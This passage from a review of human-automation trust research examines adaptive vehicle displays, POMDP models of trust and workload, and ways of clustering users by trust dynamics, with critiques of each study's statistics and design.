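Other researchers change how the car drives. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) describes a POMDP that accounts for trust when planning for the vehicle. In its simulator study, people reported their trust continuously with buttons on the steering wheel, so the researchers did not have to infer it from reliance. In *An Approach to Adapting Automated Vehicle Behaviour to Real-Time User Trust*, Boyko (2024) adapted a simulated car's speed to the user's trust. The experiment had 45 participants in one adaptive group and two control groups. Akash and colleagues preferred to vary information because a system that changes its driving must guarantee that every variation is safe.

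The most detailed recent trial of an adaptive display involved passengers. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), 74 people watched simulated rides in a Level 4 car online over three days. The windshield could display detected road users, predicted paths and the car's planned route, with 16 adjustable settings. An optimisation algorithm looked for settings that raised participants' ratings of trust, safety and other qualities while lowering their rated mental workload. After the first day, some participants kept their design and others had it optimised again each day from their latest ratings.

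In the group with continued optimisation, average workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale, and trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 on a five-point scale. This group's workload advantage over the group with frozen designs changed significantly across the days (p = 0.021). Trust differed clearly between the groups overall, but the gap did not change significantly from day to day, so some of it may have existed on the first day, before the groups were treated differently. Colley and colleagues, however, describe the first-day scores as close.

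The frozen group also saw the same design three times, and its ratings of appearance and usefulness declined. A third group with random daily changes would show how much of the benefit came from novelty. The algorithm's objective was to maximise trust, with no measure of whether that trust was warranted. That goal may be acceptable for a passenger who does no driving, but it would be dangerous for a Level 2 driver.

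The display's content may matter as much as its timing. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reports a study of interfaces meant to help drivers cope with silent failures, in which the automation goes wrong without warning. Showing what the car perceives improved drivers' awareness of the situation. Displays that included the car's planned manoeuvres raised only their trust. The boxes in the 2020 study show what the car perceives, so turning them off to reduce workload could also make failures harder to notice. Drivers were also more aware but less trusting at night, which suggests that a controller may need to account for lighting as well as pedestrians.

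The Purdue group has since added perceived risk to the states it estimates. In the 2026 simulator study by Jeevanandam and Jain, drivers passed through construction zones and rated their trust, workload and perceived risk at intersections. One participant tended to use the automation when their trust was above 0.65 and their perceived risk below 0.3, on scales from 0 to 1. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), found that the states that influence reliance differ between drivers.

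Jeevanandam and Jain's estimator predicted reliance with an average AUC of 0.74 at 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 at 60 seconds, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 for the particle filter. These predictions are useful but far from certain, and they exclude three people who never switched the automation on or off during the period used for fitting. The automation made no errors on the route, so the study could not show whether the estimates would help a driver who trusts a faulty car. They did not use the estimates to control a display, and they list a closed-loop test as future work.

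## Adjusting the model to different users, and later alternatives

The Purdue policies treat every user as an average of the people in the training data. An invented example shows what this can cost. Suppose there are two kinds of user, in equal numbers. Steady users accept 95% of light-armour recommendations and wary users accept 45%, and neither kind ever changes. A general model that predicts each choice from the last one, as the fitted trust model nearly does, would compare with the truth as follows:

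| User's last answer | General model's prediction that they accept the next | Truth for a steady user | Truth for a wary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 79% | 95% | 45% |
| Rejected | 49% | 95% | 45% |

When a steady user makes a rare rejection, the general model wrongly estimates that their trust has collapsed, and the controller changes the display in response. A model that tracked the user's type would be much less prone to this error. After five acceptances, it would put the chance that the user is steady at 98%. One rejection would lower this to 79%, and the predicted chance of the user accepting the next recommendation would be 85% instead of 49%.

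### Followers and Preservers

In *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation*, McMahon, Akash, Reid and Jain (2020) looked for a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person. They sorted participants in a reconnaissance mission into clusters and gave each cluster its own POMDP. Two clusters represented the sample best. The researchers called people with a high propensity to trust automation "Followers" and those with a low propensity "Preservers".

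Their method, model-based clustering, groups people by which model best predicts their behaviour. A typical algorithm of this kind works much like Baum-Welch, but with cluster membership as an extra unknown:

1. Start with two different models and a guess at the share of people each one describes.
2. Calculate how probable each person's whole record is under each model. Combined with the shares, this gives the probability that the person belongs to each cluster.
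3. Refit both models, counting each person's data in proportion to those probabilities, and update the shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the memberships settle.

In the invented example, a user who accepts seven out of ten light-armour recommendations exactly matches the average rate. The algorithm would give this user an 88% probability of being wary, because three rejections in ten would be very unusual for a steady user.

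The designer has to choose the number of clusters, and each extra cluster has to improve the fit enough to justify its added parameters. In the 2020 reconnaissance model, a second cluster would add 59 parameters (another 58, plus the share of people in it). To pass the AIC test, it would have to make each of the 196 participants' records about 35% more probable on average, which is a modest improvement for a record of 45 decisions. Two models could easily pass even if people's readiness to trust varied smoothly, with no natural groups. The result therefore supports using two models, but it doesn't establish that there are two distinct types of people.

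The group computed a transparency policy for each cluster and concluded that a general policy would not calibrate people's trust optimally. The main risk differs between the clusters, since a Follower is more likely to accept faulty advice and a Preserver to reject correct advice. In the general 2020 model, thermal images tended to lower high trust and raise low trust. If the same holds within each cluster, we would expect a Follower's policy to use the images mostly to reduce over-trust and a Preserver's mostly to prevent disuse.

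Comparing computed policies can't show how much tailoring the policy to Followers matters, because an exact policy for the Followers' model always scores at least as well on that model as the general policy does. A real test would give some Followers the general policy and others the tailored one, then compare how well the two groups decide.

### Other ways of dividing people

Akash later worked at Honda on *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021), which also found two clusters of people, "confident" and "skeptical". The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly when the automation performed badly and had more of it during the recovery.

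Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found three types. Their 45 participants each searched 100 simulated houses, while a drone advised them whether to send in an armoured robotic vehicle first. After every house, they rated their trust on a slider. The model predicts a person's trust from their accumulated experience:

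expected trust = α / (α + β)

Good advice adds a fixed amount to α, and bad advice adds another fixed amount to β. The researchers fitted both amounts, and the starting values of α and β, to each person. Someone who starts with α = 6 and β = 4 has an expected trust of 0.60. If bad advice adds 2 to β, one piece of bad advice lowers this person's expected trust to 0.50.

The researchers grouped people by their general level of trust and how well the model predicted it. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high, predictable trust, and "disbelievers" had low, predictable trust. The trust of "oscillators" changed rapidly and was hard to predict.

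The last group may reflect how the model works as much as how the people in it behave. Because α and β keep growing, each new event moves expected trust less than earlier ones did. Once α and β reach 60 and 40, the same failure lowers expected trust by only 0.01. The model will therefore fit badly for anyone whose trust still swings widely after 80 houses, whatever the reason.

A designer would like to know a user's type before the first decision. Bhat and colleagues gave participants personality and attitude surveys before the task. Disbelievers expected less of automation than Bayesian decision makers (p = 0.005) and oscillators (p = 0.023) did, and were less extroverted than oscillators (p = 0.009). Oscillators were also more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers, but participants reported their frustration after the task, so it can't be used to sort users in advance.

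These are differences between group averages in a small sample, so they do not show that a survey can classify an individual correctly. Showing that would require predicting the types of new people more accurately than by assigning everyone to the most common type, a method that can be right more than half the time. The trust model had no workload state, although participants filled in a workload questionnaire at the end.

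The 2025 study *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* compared individual, cluster and general models directly. Its 51 participants supervised a formation of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. They chose how widely the robots spread out, reported rises and falls in their trust, and did subtractions on the side. The model updates trust at each step:

T[k+1] = A·T[k] + B·P[k] + G

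T is trust, and P compares the robots' recent rate of finding survivors with a benchmark based on their rate so far. The numbers A, B and G have one set of values when performance is above the benchmark and another when it is below, so trust can fall faster than it rises.

The researchers fitted the models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second. They found three clusters:

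- **Ambivalent (59% of people).** A shortfall in performance moved trust about 2.7 times as far as an equally large surplus.
- **Pessimistic (33%).** These people were quick to lose trust and slow to gain it. Oddly, the average value of B is negative in this cluster, which means that better performance pushes predicted trust down. They may have been reacting to something the model leaves out.
- **Optimistic (8%).** This group, which has only about four people, was quick to gain trust and slow to lose it.

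The general model's largest error for any one person was greater than that of any cluster model. The pessimistic and optimistic cluster models also had smaller maximum errors than the individual models, probably because the individual models had fitted quirks of the first session. These maximums probably overstate the clusters' advantage, because each cluster's maximum probably covers only its own members, and the worst error among four people will usually be smaller than the worst among 51 even if the model is no better. Comparing average errors for the same people under each model would be fairer.

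The study estimated trust but did not use the estimates to control anything, and it had no workload state.

### Choosing between a general, a cluster and an individual model

The choice depends mostly on how much data the designer has and how long each user stays. For the 2020 reconnaissance model, the options compare roughly like this:

| | General | Two clusters | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
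| Parameters | 58 | 117 | 58 for each user |
| Training data for the precision of the 2020 fit | 588 missions | About 1,176 missions | 588 missions from each user |
| What a new user must provide | Nothing | Enough choices to reveal their cluster | All the training data |

A cluster model can be less accurate than a general one if the clusters differ little and the sample is small. If the group had split its existing data evenly between two clusters, a rare action would have had about 41 moves that started in low trust, instead of 82. The margin of error on the chance of regaining trust would have grown from 11 percentage points to 15, and it would have been even wider for Followers, who are rarely in low trust.

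Fitting a model to each user from scratch is not feasible for this task. One person would need roughly 24 hours of continuous play to complete 588 missions at about two and a half minutes each, and their habits would probably have changed by then.

Identifying a new user's cluster is faster, but not immediate. With the invented acceptance rates of 95% and 45%, a controller would need about five light-armour recommendations to identify a steady user with 95% confidence. Only half the recommendations are for light armour, and people nearly always accept the others, so this would take about ten of the mission's 15 buildings. If the rates were 80% and 60%, it would take more than four missions.

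The controller can adapt to a user before it is sure of the user's type. A designer could add type to the model as a third hidden variable that never changes, which would raise the number of states from four to eight. The belief about type would start at each type's share of the population and shift with each answer, and Q-MDP would use that belief to weight the displays. The benefit would be small for a short mission like this one, unless the clusters were very different, and larger for an aid that the same person uses every day.

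### The same model in a different task

*Collaborative Decision Making with Responsible AI* (2024), a study from Southeast University in Nanjing, keeps the structure of the Purdue model and fits it to new data. Thirty students judged whether targets were threats, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The lowest of four transparency levels showed only the AI's verdict. The others added one, two or three indicators, each giving a probability that the target was a threat. Participants made 25 decisions at each level and saw their score after each decision. They lost 20 points for missing a threat and 5 for a false alarm.

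The estimates are remarkably close to those from the reconnaissance mission:

| | Reconnaissance, 2020 | Threat identification, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting in high trust | 87% | 87% |
| Chance of agreeing in high trust | 97.9% | 93.5% |
| Chance of agreeing in low trust | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Chance of starting in high workload | 69% | 73% |
| Average response in low workload | 0.70 s | 0.90 s |
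| Average response in high workload | 2.97 s | 4.28 s |

Again, the trust state records little more than the latest answer, and caution registers as trust. When the AI reported a threat, people in the low-trust state moved to the high-trust state with a probability of at least 92% at every transparency level, well above the AI's accuracy.

The workload results differ more. The bare verdict was most likely to move people into high workload and keep them there, and two indicators were best at keeping workload low. The researchers suggest that people hesitate when they cannot check a verdict. The 2020 fit showed a milder version of this pattern, in which medium transparency relieved high workload better than low transparency did. A few numbers also take much less time to read than seven thermal images.

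The indicators were unusually informative. At least one displayed indicator was between 80% and 90% when the AI missed a threat, and none was above 20% when it raised a false alarm. A participant who answered "threat" whenever any indicator exceeded 50% would have been right every time. They would have agreed with the AI exactly when it was correct, and the model would have counted each AI error they caught as a loss of trust.

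The model also had little data for its size, with 74 parameters and 3,000 decisions, compared with 58 parameters and 8,820 decisions in 2020. Each of the rarer actions would have come up only about 72 times after another decision in the same set, mostly when the user was already in high trust. Some of the fitted transition probabilities are exactly 100%, more likely because there were too few cases than because people are perfectly predictable.

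The study modelled both trust and workload from real people's behaviour but left computing a transparency policy to later work, so there was no controller to test.

### Separating judgement from a readiness to agree

Signal detection theory could fill the gap in the Purdue reward, which gives no credit for telling good advice from bad. Herse and colleagues built it into their controller for the pneumonia task. They treat a correct recommendation as the signal, so H becomes the share of correct recommendations that a user accepts and F the share of faulty ones. Here are two invented users of an aid that is right half the time:

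| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct recommendations | 90% | 70% |
| Accepts faulty recommendations | 50% | 70% |
| Accepts recommendations overall | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 | 0 |
| Bias c | −0.64 | −0.52 |

Overall compliance is the same for both users, but their sensitivity shows that only User A can tell good advice from bad. The negative bias means both lean towards accepting advice.

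The controller does not make full use of this distinction. It sorts the bias into five levels and uses only that level to estimate whether trust is low, moderate or high. Users A and B fall into the same level, so the controller would treat their behaviour the same way. Sensitivity can affect its choices only through the reward, which depends on whether the user's accuracy improves.

That reward is very noisy because the controller compares accuracy on one batch of ten cases with accuracy on the previous batch. For a user who is right 60% of the time, chance alone typically changes the number of correct answers by about two. The scoring is also lopsided, because one more correct answer earns 3 points and one fewer loses only 2. A user whose accuracy only fluctuates by chance would therefore produce a positive reward on average.

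Unlike the Purdue controllers, this one adjusts to each user as it runs. It starts from a general model and updates the transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards after every round, which avoids fixed clusters and a separate training period. But it needs the right answer in half of all cases, which came to 1,000 cases per user in the simulation. A radiologist's aid would rarely have these answers straight away. They would be easier to get in the reconnaissance task, since each search reveals what was in the building.

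The adaptive aid's advantage over the plain and random ones was measured on simulated users. The simulation was based on the behaviour of 118 real people, who changed their answer in 26% of cases when the aid added nothing, 23% when it showed a disclaimer and 22% when it asked for more information. With such small average effects, a controller can gain little by choosing between these features, unless they affect some people much more than others. The model also has no workload state.

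### Replacing workload with self-confidence

Williams and colleagues keep trust as a hidden state but add self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task. They assume people decide whether to rely on automation based on both. Tracking both could help identify why a user disagrees with the automation. A user who rejects a robot's all-clear may have lost trust in the robot or become more confident in their own reading of the images. The 2020 model would record low trust in either case, although the user may need reassurance about the robot only in the first.

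In Williams and colleagues' self-report data, low self-confidence was associated with poor performance whether trust was low or high. A controller that tracked only trust would miss this association. Different combinations of trust and self-confidence also led to different patterns of reliance.

Their model is a POMDP without a reward function, so it can't rank one action above another. It uses data from real people and does not include workload. The researchers listed a controller that calibrates trust and self-confidence as future work.

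Trust and self-confidence may still not fully explain reliance. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* notes that earlier studies often treated reliance as the result of a cost-benefit analysis, and offers a Markov model of trust as an alternative. Both trust and cost-benefit analysis matter in the reconnaissance task, where the latter alone can justify choosing heavy armour.

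### A theory of overload without trust

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, leave trust out and model autonomy, which they define as a person's sense of control over their decisions. They argue that too much explanation can harm decisions even when people rightly trust an accurate AI, because processing it uses up working memory and makes them feel less in control. Autonomy, A, changes over time according to this equation:

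dA = μ(I)·A·dt + σ·A·dW

The last term adds random fluctuations. The trend, μ, depends on the information level I, which runs from 0 to 5:

μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05·I − 0.01·I²

A user's autonomy tends to grow when the information level is below about 1.5 and to shrink when it is higher. People stop using the AI when their autonomy falls below a limit, which is lower for those with more working memory. At an information level of 4, someone who can hold four items in working memory would stop using the AI after about 25 minutes on average.

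The best policy in this model is all or nothing. It supplies information at the maximum rate while autonomy is high and little information has built up, and otherwise supplies none. Margondai and Mouloua compared it with two extremes in 1,000 simulated runs:

| Policy | Decision quality | Users who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 7.8 | 47% |
| Always maximum information | 6.4 | 96% |
| No information | 4.1 | 10% |

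The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative, a fixed moderate level. In a separate analysis of constant levels, level 2 had a decision quality of 8.4, higher than the adaptive policy's 7.8. The two scores may not be directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that adapting the display works better than a well-chosen fixed one.

The simulated users also follow the equations that produced the policy, and the policy treats their autonomy as known, whereas a real controller would have to infer it. The theory includes workload only as an assumed effect of information and has no behavioural signal to measure it. Margondai and Mouloua took the parameters from earlier research or chose them to reproduce its general patterns, and did not test any people. They report an ongoing experiment that varies the complexity of explanations while measuring people's autonomy and working memory.
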